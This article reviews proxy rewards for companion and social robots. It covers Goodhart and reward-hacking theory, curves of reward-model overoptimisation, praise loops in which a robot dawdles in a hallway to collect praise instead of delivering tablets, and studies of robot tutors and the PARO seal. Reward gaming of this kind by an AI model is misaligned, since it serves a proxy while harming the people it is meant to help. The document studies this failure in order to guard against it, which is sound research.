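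In a companion robot, a fault that lets one odd behaviour register thousands of smiles could cause an error like this. John and colleagues also link heavy tails to a higher risk of proxy failure, reasoning that some actions may then raise the proxy very efficiently while damaging the goal.

Developers often penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its behaviour before training. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward and stay close to the original by the usual measure, but are no more useful. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, training with the same penalty can still produce large gains in that value. The reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, but a reward model for smiles might behave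 differently.

Both results assume that error and value are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's Law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and shows that the tails still matter. When both value and error have light tails, making them dependent does not change the kind of effect that occurs. When only the error has heavy tails, the paper gives an example in which overoptimisation occurs.

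### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise before the benefit starts to fall. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label pairs of chatbot answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. Then they optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models and used the large model to check the result.

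They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the small model picks its favourite. To compare different amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the new distribution of answers had moved from the original. Their distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

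d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The gold reward, counted from 0 at the start, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly the curve then bends down. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond the peak, the small model's score keeps improving while the gold reward falls.

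With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The gold reward is 1 at that point, compared with 0.83 when choosing from 10 answers and 0.81 when choosing from 10,000. A developer who looked only at the small model's scores would think that choosing from 10,000 had worked best, even though it gave a slightly lower gold reward than choosing from 10.

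Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold reward. Adding a penalty for distance during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, so in these experiments it worked much like stopping early. Limiting optimisation in these ways is one possible remedy for proxy failure.

The weak point of the design is the gold model, which imperfectly stands in for human judges, and even perfect human judges would supply only ratings. The curves therefore compare a proxy with a better proxy. For a companion robot, there could be a further gap between the gold reward and any lasting relief from loneliness.

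Later work supports the shape of the curve but not the idea that every measure must follow it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that choose among sampled answers, including best-of-n. This can hold only under some conditions on the error, because the true value never falls in the table above. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that trained policies on imperfect rewards in many small artificial environments. The true reward rose and then fell in about a fifth of them. That is often enough to worry a developer, and it agrees with the claim that proxy failure is frequently partial or absent.

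### When the proxy leaves something out

An accurate measure can also do harm if it is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who values several features of the world and a machine whose reward includes only some of them. The features compete for a limited resource, such as time or money, so beyond some point the machine can raise one only by lowering another. If it keeps optimising, it diverts all the resources it can from the features that the reward omits.

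Suppose a man has four free hours each evening. He spends x hours talking to a companion and has y hours left for friends, exercise and sleep. Let the value of his evening be

U = ln x + ln y, where x + y = 4

and let the companion's reward be x alone. The logarithm makes the first minutes of each activity worth more than later ones.

| Hours with the companion | Hours for everything else | Value of the evening |
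|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 3.9 | 0.1 | −0.94 |
| 3.99 | 0.01 | −3.22 |

The companion helps him at first. Once he spends more than two hours with it, every increase in its reward harms him more than it helps him, and his loss grows without limit as y approaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward indefinitely leads to arbitrarily low value.

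A different way of valuing the same evening removes the catastrophe. If its value is √x + √y, it reaches 2.83 when he divides his time equally and falls only to 2 when the companion takes all four hours. A developer should therefore ask how bad things can get when the companion neglects something. Losing an hour of television does limited harm, whereas a man who stops taking his heart medicine may die. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person may do much better if they can update the reward as things change, which the simple version of the theorem does not allow.

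### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a developer could optimise a proxy without any such worry. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Formally, let J(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns on average and P(π) the proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, for which

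P(π′) > P(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

Getting the order of the actions right is not enough. Suppose a robot has three actions, and this time smiles and benefit rank them identically:

| Action | Chance of a smile | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on the weather | 0.1 | 1 |
| Tell a joke | 0.4 | 2 |
| Suggest a call to her daughter | 0.8 | 6 |

If the robot must always take the same action, more smiles always mean more benefit. This no longer holds if it can choose at random each evening. A robot that suggests the call 30% of the time and otherwise comments on the weather produces an average of 0.31 smiles and 2.5 units of benefit. A robot that always jokes produces an average of 0.4 smiles and 2 units. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the smiles and lowers the benefit, so the proxy is hackable.

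In this example, the proxy would be safe for every mixture only if benefit rose in a straight line with the chance of a smile. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or one of the two rewards is constant. Useful exceptions exist when the robot has only a finite set of policies. Under this strict definition, a proxy is hackable even if the harmful change is tiny or no training procedure would ever make it.

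Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is closer to how developers choose measures. They start from a reference policy, such as the robot's behaviour before training, and require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy.

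The definition applies when a developer checks the smiles, finds that they correlate with benefit, and trains on them in good faith. This case is more worrying than that of the joking robot introduced at the start, which the definition excludes. That robot's smiles ran counter to benefit from the beginning, so they would count as an open failure.

It also allows a calculation of how far she can trust them. Measure the true reward X and the proxy Y in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Y then splits into a part that follows X and a part Z that is uncorrelated with it:

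Y = rX + √(1 − r²) Z

Training raises the average of Y, and some of the rise may come from Z. How much can come from Z depends on how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this with the chi-squared divergence χ², which is 0 when the robot behaves exactly as before. The average of Z can't exceed √χ², so

gain in X ≥ [gain in Y − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] / r

If the average smile score has risen by 2 standard deviations, √χ² must be at least 2. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula guarantees some real benefit as long as √χ² stays below about 4.6. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit is about 2.1, barely above the minimum of 2. Above the limit, the woman may still have benefited, but the rise in smiles no longer guarantees it. Barrett and colleagues reported a correlation of .31 between expressions and emotions. The correlation between smiles and lasting benefit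 may be higher or lower, but if it is anywhere near .31 for a companion robot, a developer who trains hard on smiles will soon need other evidence that the robot is helping.

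## What happens when a robot learns from people's reactions?

Engineers have trained robots using people's smiles, laughter, tones of voice and pats on the head. Most of the trials were small, but some of the problems that theory predicts already appeared in them, as did one that is specific to praise.

### Kinds of reward

Akalin and Loutfi sort the rewards of social robots into three groups. In interactive reinforcement learning, which most of the studies in their survey use, the reward comes from a person's feedback, which may be explicit, such as a button press, or implicit, such as a smile. In intrinsically motivated learning, the robot usually earns reward by keeping an internal state close to its best level. For example, designers might give it a simulated need for company that grows whenever it is alone. In task-driven learning, the reward depends on how well the robot or the person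 performs a task.

Ritschel, Baur and André (2017), in *Adapting a Robot’s Linguistic Style Based on Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe several earlier robots that learned from people or from tasks:

| Robot | Kind of reward | What earned reward | What the robot adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO, a robot dog | Explicit feedback | A caress instead of a tap | How politely it behaved |
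| Nico | Explicit feedback | An approving tone of voice | How it waved |
| Robovie-II | Implicit feedback | Fewer signs of discomfort in a person's movement and gaze | Its distance, gaze, speed and timing |
| iCat, a chess companion | Implicit feedback and the state of the game | A rise in the estimated chance that a child felt good | Its way of offering support |
| A therapy robot for people who have had a stroke | Task performance | Exercises that the patient did | Its speed, distance and style of therapy |

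The therapy robot's reward is close to its intended goal, because patients need to do the exercises. A companion robot often has nothing comparable to count. A person listening to a story produces no score, so Ritschel and colleagues used social signals instead.

Their own robot, a Reeti, talked about the characters in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and learned how extraverted to sound. Software estimated the listener's engagement from cues such as posture and gesture, and the robot's reward was the change in this estimate from one description to the next. In simulations, the robot learned each listener's preferred style, and relearned it when the preference changed, as long as the readings were not too noisy. But the simulated listeners always became more engaged when the style suited them, so the simulations did not test whether engagement is a reliable sign of what real listeners prefer.

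Other projects have used engagement even where the goal was something else. *Learning on the Job* (2022) describes Lindsey, a guide robot in an archaeology gallery that learned to maximise visitors' estimated engagement. The researchers asked whether this would make interactions last longer, but a museum presumably also wants its visitors to learn about archaeology. Goren Gordon and colleagues wanted a robot tutor to help preschool children learn more over the long term. According to Ritschel and colleagues, its reward depended only on how positive and engaged each child appeared.

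Akalin and Loutfi published their survey in 2021, before robots commonly used large language models for conversation. A robot that uses one starts with a policy that another company may already have trained on strangers' ratings. The robot can then adjust that policy in response to its owner's smiles, but she also gets whatever behavior those ratings encouraged.

### When people know that the robot is reading their faces

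People who train a machine by pressing keys tend to give plenty of feedback at the start and very little later, which is one reason to use their facial expressions instead. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72. The visitors trained a program to play a version of Super Mario by pressing keys for good and bad moves. The researchers told some of them that the program would also learn from their facial expressions, but it learned only from the key presses because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a museum.

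Visitors who believed their faces counted tended to exaggerate their expressions. This helped a model trained on the recordings predict from people's faces which key they were pressing. In a simulation, a program could then learn the game from the predicted key presses alone.

The exaggeration makes faces easier to read but less like implicit feedback. A woman who knows her robot is watching can teach it with a deliberate frown. This may be convenient for her and the developer, but her expressions then show what she wants the robot to do, and the developer can no longer treat them as unprompted evidence of how she feels.

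### The joke-telling robot

In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) built a real robot that told jokes and learned from smiles. The robot, another Reeti, had 108 jokes of three types, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds, and could combine a grimace with a joke or a sound. It learned which category of action to choose, then picked an example at random to avoid repeating the same joke. After trying every category once, it chose the one with the highest expected reward about nine times in ten and otherwise chose a category at random.

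A webcam and a microphone supplied the feedback. Software estimated, two and a half times a second, the probability that the listener was smiling and the probability that the listener was laughing. The reward for a joke was

R = ½ × (mean smile probability) + ½ × (mean laughter probability)

with both averages starting at the punchline. If the smile probability averaged 0.6 and the laughter probability 0.2, the joke earned 0.4. The laughter average included only readings from after the software had detected a laugh, which gave laughs more weight. A sound or a grimace has no punchline, so the measurement began with the action.

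The formula treated the software's confidence as a measure of intensity, so a smile counted as bigger when the software was surer of it, though poor lighting could also lower that confidence. Weber and colleagues put the accuracy of their detectors at about 80%. Their laughter classifier had correctly labelled 84% of the frames in a database of conversations. The figure for smiles was 79%, but it came from an earlier classifier that they replaced with commercial software for this study.

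Timing also caused errors. Some listeners reacted before the measurement began or after it ended, and a late laugh could be credited to the next joke. Weber and colleagues say these errors were uncommon and expect later learning to correct them.

In the test, 24 students each sat through two sessions of 25 robot actions. In one session, the robot learned from their reactions, and in the other it chose its actions at random. Half the students met the learning robot first. Nobody told them how the two versions differed.

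Over both sessions, the rewards of the two versions differed by an average of only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Weber and colleagues concluded that learning had no effect. They reported t = 1.714 and p = .022, which would normally indicate an effect. But these values don't match the reported mean of 0.0123 and standard error of 0.0157, which give a t of about 0.78 and a one-sided p of about .22. The value 1.714 is the threshold that t must exceed in a one-sided test on 24 people at the 5% level. Both reported values therefore look like mistakes, and the conclusion is probably right.

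The researchers then compared only the first sessions, with 12 students in each group. The learning robot earned significantly more reward (p = .02), a large difference of 0.87 standard deviations. They attribute the conflicting results to first impressions. Students who began with the learning robot stayed amused when it switched to random choices, while those who began with the random robot remained less amused after it started to learn.

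A simpler explanation is that one group may have contained more people who smile easily. Each group's amusement hardly changed when the robot changed, as one would expect if learning made no difference. The groups had rated their own sense of humour similarly, but this is a weak check on how readily someone smiles at a webcam. Weber and colleagues also turned to the first sessions only after finding nothing in their planned comparison. The result is worth testing again with more people, but it is not good evidence that the robot had learned what its listeners found funny.

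When the researchers asked which version the students preferred, 54% chose whichever had come last, 25% chose the first, and the others couldn't say. On some questions, the students rated the random robot as funnier. Weber and colleagues suspect that they liked its variety. The learning robot chose the same category at least seven times in 88% of cases, compared with 17% for the random robot. A reward that scores one action at a time can reflect monotony only after people have begun to smile less, and with only 25 actions, the robot had little time to recover. Its early favourites may also have been due to luck, since it had tried each category only once.

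### A robot waiter and a literacy robot

A robot is more likely to learn something useful when the person can judge the result for herself. *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* describes a humanoid waiter that learned how to approach customers and where to stand. The researchers first trained it on judgements, collected online, about which approaches were appropriate. It then adapted to each customer, using either what the customer said or an estimate of emotion from the customer's face.

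All 21 participants interacted with the different versions of the robot waiter. They rated it as more enjoyable and sociable, and its position as more appropriate, when it adapted than when it relied on its original training or acted at random. This was true for both facial and verbal rewards, though the finding doesn't establish which type of reward works better. The ratings are still proxy signals, but people can judge whether a waiter is standing too close much better than they can judge whether a companion robot will leave them less lonely in six months.

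Developers can also add a measure of the goal to the reward. In 2019, Hae Won Park and colleagues reported a three-month trial in schools of a robot that exchanged stories with children aged four to six who were learning English. The robot chose stories for each child using a reward that combined the child's engagement with signs of learning. The researchers divided 67 children among this robot, a robot with a fixed sequence of stories, and no robot. Children with the personalised robot were more engaged, learned and remembered more of the target words, and used more of the target sentence structures.

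This is stronger evidence than the joke study, because new words are part of what the teachers wanted and children cannot produce them out of politeness. But no group had a robot that learned from engagement alone, so the benefit may have come from including learning in the reward, or from adapting the stories to each child by any sensible measure. A designer who combines the two measures must also decide how much engagement should count relative to new words. If it counts for too much, the robot may choose an easy story that a child loves over a harder one that would teach her more.

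### The praise loop

People who train machines usually praise them more than they punish them. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, checked this in the records of 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more praise than punishment, including eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear even ten lines in a game. The remaining trainer gave equal amounts of each.

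This kindness causes trouble when the robot adds up the praise. Suppose a robot has to bring an older woman her tablets, which takes five steps, and she says "good" after each step. If each "good" is worth 1, the robot earns 5 for the delivery. It could instead shuttle back and forth in the hallway. If she says "good" whenever it comes towards her and nothing when it moves away, it earns an average of 0.5 a step for as long as it continues.

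The robot's choice depends on the discount factor γ, the weight on later rewards. Finishing the job is worth

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ = (1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ)

and dawdling for ever is worth

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − γ)

Finishing is worth more only if 1 − γ⁵ is greater than 0.5, which means that γ must be below about 0.87.

| γ | Value of finishing | Value of dawdling | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
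| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Brings the tablets |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | Brings the tablets |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.5 | Brings the tablets |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 5.0 | Stays in the hallway |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 50.0 | Stays in the hallway |

Far-sightedness makes the robot useless here, although it usually helps a learning system. At γ = 0.99, the woman would have to add a bonus of about 47 to the last step to get her tablets. At γ = 1, no finite bonus would be enough, because the praise in the hallway adds up to infinity. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit.

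Knox and Stone looked for the problem in the hill-climbing task, using models of the feedback that 19 of the trainers had given. When a program learned from these models with γ = 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and 18 did so at γ = 0.99. The programs often did well at first, then suddenly got worse. Knox and Stone watched five of them and found that each was repeating a loop. As γ rose, the programs collected more predicted praise but performed worse at the task.

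The original trainers had taught a program that counted only immediate reward, so they might have behaved differently with one that also counted future reward. Knox and Stone tested this in a second experiment, in which 42 people trained a simulated robot to cross a small maze while it learned with one of five values of γ. Performance fell as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was significant (p = .0006). Some trainers adapted by punishing more, but 35 of the 42 still created at least one loop in which the robot received more praise than punishment. These included half of the trainers who punished more than they praised overall.

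### Why people create the loop

A learner can treat praise as a reward to seek or as information about how it should behave. A child who gets a sticker for using the toilet may conclude that this is a good way to get stickers, or that using the toilet was the right thing to do. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed an experiment to find out which conclusion teachers expect learners to draw.

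The study's 39 participants trained cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each dog took a single step, and the participant responded on a scale from −1, a mild electric shock, to +1, a few treats. The researchers added up the responses along a circular route that went up the path and back through the garden. A dog walking this route would have earned an average of +1.20 per lap, despite the punishments in the garden. The total was positive for 36 participants.

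Participants thought that dogs cared about later rewards, since 92% said that a dog would prefer getting two scoldings followed by four praisings to getting nothing. They evidently had not noticed that their own feedback offered the dogs a similar trade-off.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight imaginary days. The dog's steps were fixed in advance, but it appeared to improve and walked the circle on the last day. The average total was lower, at +0.67, and 24 of the 37 gave a positive total. Many had started to wean the dog off rewards, though they still praised it for correct steps.

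*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a later paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, reanalyses the first experiment and adds new ones. One tested whether mixing treats and words had confused people. Forty participants used only physical rewards and punishments, such as a rub or a shock, and another forty used only praise and scolding. Thirty-six people in the first group and 35 in the second created a loop that would have been worth walking for the dog, by their own account of what dogs like. People apparently use even physical rewards, such as a biscuit, to communicate that an action was right.

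The participants in these experiments responded to cartoons and never saw a dog walk in circles for an hour. An owner who saw that might stop praising the dog. But Knox and Stone's trainers could watch their robot fail, and most of them still created loops.

### Ways out of the loop

The simplest remedy is to set γ to 0, so that the robot maximizes only the next reward. It then brings the tablets, since a correct step earns 1 and a step in the hallway earns 0.5 on average. Earlier projects had tended to use low values of γ, but nobody had remarked on the pattern. The drawback, according to Knox and Stone's *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015), is that the trainer has to micromanage. Her praise can teach the robot which step to take in each place, but not what the steps are for, so if a chair blocks the way, she may have to teach it a new route.

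Knox and Stone also tried making the task continuous, so that a robot that reached the goal returned to the start and could keep earning reward. In the tablet example, finishing would no longer end the praise. The robot would earn 1 per step by repeating the job and 0.5 per step by dawdling, so at γ = 0.99 the discounted totals would be 100 and 50. In the maze, robots trained this way generally did well at every γ below 1. Knox and Stone describe the run at 0.99 as the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward. They also found evidence that far-sighted robots could learn where the goal was, which helps when the route changes.

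This remedy worked in a maze of 30 squares, where the program could revise its estimate for every square about 40 times per step. In larger environments, programs usually focus on revising estimates for places near the robot. When Knox and Stone introduced this limitation, performance fell even in the continuous task, apparently because of the surplus of praise. Another problem in a home is that a robot that expects praise for a second delivery has an incentive to bring the tablets twice.

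The remedy also works only if correct steps keep earning more than wrong ones. Ho and colleagues found that people's praise fades as the learner improves. If the woman's praise for a correct step falls from 1 to 0.4 while the hallway still earns 0.5, the robot will go back to the hallway. Li and colleagues describe a method by James MacGlashan and others that allows for this. It assumes that praise for a correct action shrinks towards zero as the robot masters it, and uses the praise to adjust the policy directly instead of adding it up.

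Rewarding changes can remove some loops too. Ritschel and colleagues' storytelling robot earned the difference between the listener's engagement now, E₁, and a moment before, E₀. Over n steps, the total without discounting is

(E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + … + (Eₙ − Eₙ₋₁) = Eₙ − E₀

A robot earns no net reward by boring its listener and then regaining her attention. However, the simulated robot also received 0.5 whenever engagement stayed the same, to reward it for preventing a fall, so it could keep earning reward indefinitely by holding engagement steady.

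The experiments with dogs suggest that a robot should treat praise as information about which action is correct. Ho and colleagues show that a learner that does this can acquire the right behaviour from feedback that makes a reward maximiser walk in circles. The robot still has to know what the praise refers to. In the first experiment, 17 of the 39 participants tended to reward a dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. A robot that took each reward to mean "that step was correct" would learn from these teachers that walking either way along the path is correct.

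## Does a robot that people enjoy more help them more?

To answer this, researchers have to measure both a reaction and an outcome. Schools suit the work because a test can supply the outcome.

### Robot tutors

Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme (2015), in *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard*, had a Nao robot teach 7- and 8-year-olds at a British primary school to recognise prime numbers. Each child faced the robot across a large touchscreen and sorted numbers into "prime" and "not prime". The social version copied a human tutor. It used the child's name, looked back when the child looked at it, and gave extra practice on whatever the child found hard. The asocial version gave the same lessons but avoided the child's gaze and waved halfway through a sentence instead of when it said hello. A third group had the lessons from the screen alone. Guessing on the prime-number test would score 6 out of 12 on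 average.

| Tutor | Children | Score before | Score after | Gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social robot | 12 | 5.83 | 7.17 | 1.34 | .132 |
| Asocial robot | 11 | 6.27 | 8.45 | 2.18 | .027 |
| Screen only | 11 | 5.91 | 7.36 | 1.45 | .329 |

Only the asocial robot's pupils improved significantly, and Kennedy and colleagues concluded that social behaviour can harm learning, but their data are too weak to support that. Two groups may not differ even when only one improves significantly, and the paper reports no direct comparison of their gains. Calculated from the published figures, the asocial group's gain was 0.84 larger than the social group's, with a standard error of about 1.17, which gives a t of roughly 0.7. A gap at least this large would appear about half the time even if both robots taught equally well.

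The children's reactions differed more clearly. They looked at the social robot for 12.9 seconds per minute and at the asocial one for 8.9 (p = .026). During the lesson on primes, while worked examples were on the screen, these figures rose to 26.9 and 17.0. Afterwards, 64% of the asocial group said the robot was like a teacher, compared with 17% of the social group, who tended to call it a friend. Neither measure is quite the same as enjoyment. Still, a robot rewarded for holding children's gaze would have learned the social style, even though the test scores are no reason to prefer it.

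The two robots also differed in how often they repeated lessons. The social one repeated a lesson only after a mistake, so its pupils heard 22 reminders in total, compared with 44 for the other group. Kennedy and colleagues doubt that this affected learning, because among the social robot's pupils, those who heard fewer reminders tended to improve more. But those children had also made fewer mistakes, so the correlation can't show whether the reminders made a difference.

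*Robot tutor and pupils' educational ability* (Konijn and Hoorn, 2020) reports a larger experiment in which 86 Dutch pupils aged 8 to 10 practised their times tables with a Nao robot for five minutes a week over three weeks. The social robot greeted pupils by name, made eye contact, clapped and cheered "Fantastic". The neutral robot kept still and said "correct" or "wrong". On a four-minute test of 140 multiplications, pupils gained 5.4 correct answers with the social robot and 7.5 with the neutral one, but the effect of the robot's behaviour was far from significant (p = .87). The study did not measure the pupils' reactions to the robots, only how much they learned.

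Konijn and Hoorn also report that pupils who started below average gained more from the neutral robot (t = 2.81, p = .010). In their table, these pupils gained an average of 4.4 with the neutral robot (SD about 22, n = 16) and 2.2 with the social one (SD about 17, n = 27). Those figures yield a t of about 0.35, so the reported test seems to be a mistake or to compare something else. The effect of the robot's manner also did not depend significantly on ability (p > .77). The idea that weaker pupils gain more from a neutral robot is reasonable to test again, and Konijn and Hoorn say that their subgroups were too small for solid conclusions.

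### When social behaviour helps

Other experiments favour the friendlier robot, though not always because children learn more from it. *The Impact of Robot Tutor Nonverbal Social Behavior on Child Learning* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, 2017) reviews several of them. Saerbeck and colleagues (2010) found that children being taught words of a new language by a robot learned significantly more when it added gestures, encouragement and emotional expressions. Kanda and colleagues (2012) found that children preferred a robot that talked to them sociably, but learned no more from it. A robot that Gordon and colleagues (2015) designed to spread curiosity made children more curious but did not teach them more. The literacy robot rewarded for both engagement and learning did better, though its trial could not separate the two.

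The 2017 paper also uses prime numbers again, to compare five tutors: the social and asocial robots, a robot that used gaze, gesture and posture as much as possible, one that used them as little as possible, and a human. A total of 157 adults watched 42-second clips and scored each tutor for nonverbal immediacy, a measure of how close and available a person seems from things like eye contact and posture. Pupils tended to learn more from tutors with higher scores (r = 0.70), but the correlation was based on only five data points, one per tutor, and was not significant (p = .188). Some of the data had appeared in earlier papers, so this is not an independent check on the 2015 result.

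The adults gave the two robots almost the same score, 48.5 for the asocial one and 49.0 for the social one. The questionnaire measures how often a tutor gestures, and both robots gestured equally often. The 2015 experiment therefore tested the timing of social behaviour more than the amount of it. Pupils of the asocial robot still learned more, improving by 0.89 standard deviations compared with 0.51 for pupils of the social one.

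Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a tutor's cues have to fit one another. A Nao that gazes and gestures like a person may lead a child to expect a lively face, which a Nao doesn't have because its face can't move. They estimated this fit from how consistently the adults had answered the questionnaire, and found that learning tended to rise with both fit and immediacy. But a two-factor explanation could easily match the results from only five tutors even if it were wrong, so it needs to be tested on new data.

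Another explanation is that social cues help when they fit the task and distract when they don't. Konijn and Hoorn cite a 2018 review by Hein and Nathan-Roberts, who found that expressive robots helped children learn vocabulary and spoken language, and seemed to suit communicative tasks better than technical ones such as grammar. A robot that spreads its arms can help a child learn the word for "big", but the same gesture can distract a child who is working out whether 51 is prime. Konijn and Hoorn suppose that ability also matters, since a strong pupil may welcome some distraction from dull practice while a weak one may lose her place.

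This fits the language experiment and the long looks at the social robot during the lesson on primes. It also fits a 2015 study in which, according to Kennedy and colleagues, children did worse when a Nao watched them complete a worksheet than when it looked away. The five-tutor comparison fits less well, because the robot with the fewest social cues taught the same arithmetic and its pupils learned little. In a proper test, a social robot and a neutral robot would each teach both a language and arithmetic, which none of these experiments did.

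### A robotic seal in dementia care

PARO is a robotic baby seal that moves its flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and responds to touch and sound. Care homes use it to comfort people with dementia, many of whom become agitated. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 415 residents of 28 homes in Queensland. The researchers randomly assigned whole homes to one of three groups, so that residents with a seal would not share it with residents without one. In nine homes, an assistant gave each participant a PARO for 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks, and left them alone with it. In ten homes, participants received a PARO with its robotics switched off, making it a plush toy. The other nine homes provided their usual care.

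The plush toy is a valuable control because residents with the seal may do better than residents with nothing simply from having something soft to hold, or a visitor who brings it. Residents with the toy get both, so any advantage the seal has over the toy must come from the robotics. Coders timed each resident's behaviour on video, and care staff rated how agitated each resident had been over the previous two weeks. The table gives differences in standard deviations, with all ten weeks taken together.

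| Measure | PARO against the plush toy | PARO against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the object | 0.61 more | No object to look at |
| Talking to the object | 0.29 more | No object to talk to |
| Pleasure, on video | No significant difference | 0.20 more |
| Agitation, on video | No significant difference | 0.12 less |
| Agitation, rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

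The robotics got residents to look and talk more, but the trial found no further benefit from them. The seal's advantage over the toy in looking was 0.59, 0.60 and 0.68 in weeks 1, 5 and 10. Its advantage in pleasure was 0.59 in week 1 and no longer significant in week 5 or week 10. A developer who tracked only where residents were looking would have seen steady success and missed that the extra pleasure apparently wore off.

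The seal did better than usual care on the video measure of agitation but not on the staff rating. The video shows whether a resident was calmer with the seal in her lap than she had been 15 minutes earlier. The staff rating covers two weeks, most of which she spent without the seal, and is closer to measuring what her family and nurses want. But it was the weaker measurement, because many staff left the form unfinished and the paper reports changes for only 209 of the 415 residents, so the trial could have missed a real effect.

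Enjoying the seal may have had a small downside as well. Residents who had it showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks 1 and 5. The researchers reviewed the videos and traced this to a few people who were angry that the seal had interrupted them, that other residents kept handling it, or that somebody had taken it away, and those who were angry at losing it presumably liked it.

At week 15, five weeks after the sessions ended, PARO, the robotic seal, showed no significant benefit on any measure. Moyle and colleagues acknowledge that more frequent or longer sessions might have helped more. They conclude that a soft toy may be good enough where money is short, and that PARO should not replace time spent with staff.

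Residents may also differ in how much they benefit. The review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia* describes a study of a ten-week PARO programme in which people with milder impairment and less agitation gained more. It recommended using the robot seal only with people who have low or moderate agitation, which excludes the people staff most need to calm.

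### Loneliness and evaluations without a control group

There is less evidence on loneliness, the goal that many families have in mind. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, includes a controlled study by Robinson and colleagues (2013) in New Zealand. For 12 weeks, 17 residents spent two hours a week with PARO, a robot seal, while 17 others did crafts, watched films or played bingo. Loneliness fell slightly in the PARO group, but there was no main effect on quality of life. The residents also touched and talked to PARO more than they did a resident dog. The groups were so small that a few unusually cheerful people could account for the fall in loneliness.

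Another review, *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, lists this study as one of two in which PARO eased loneliness and one of seven that found some significant effect on well-being. These counts do not show how large the effects were or whether a plush toy would have matched them. In most of the earlier research, a staff member led the sessions, so nobody could tell the robot's effect from the staff member's. Moyle and colleagues therefore left residents alone with PARO.

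A company or public programme that hands out companion robots can most easily evaluate them by asking users or their carers how things were before and after the robot arrived. The PARO trial shows how misleading this can be. Staff rated residents on a scale from 14 to 70, and the average resident started at about 30.

| Group | Change in agitation after 10 weeks | Change after 15 weeks |
|---|---|---|
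| PARO | −2.7 | −4.2 |
| Plush toy | −1.7 | −2.6 |
| Usual care | +1.2 | −0.3 |

Much of the improvement in the homes with seals also appeared in the homes with toys, and none of the differences between groups was significant. A home that had only handed out seals, with no other group for comparison, could have reported a fall of 2.7 points as a success, and then done the same with the larger fall recorded five weeks after the seals had gone.

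Surveys of current users can exaggerate a robot's benefits further by leaving out people who have stopped using it. Suppose a programme gives robots to 100 people and the robots make 30 of them less lonely. Within six months, 50 of the other 70 put theirs away. Even if everyone answers honestly, a survey of the remaining 50 users will show that the robot helped 60% of them, twice the true share.

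### Trust in a robot that has failed

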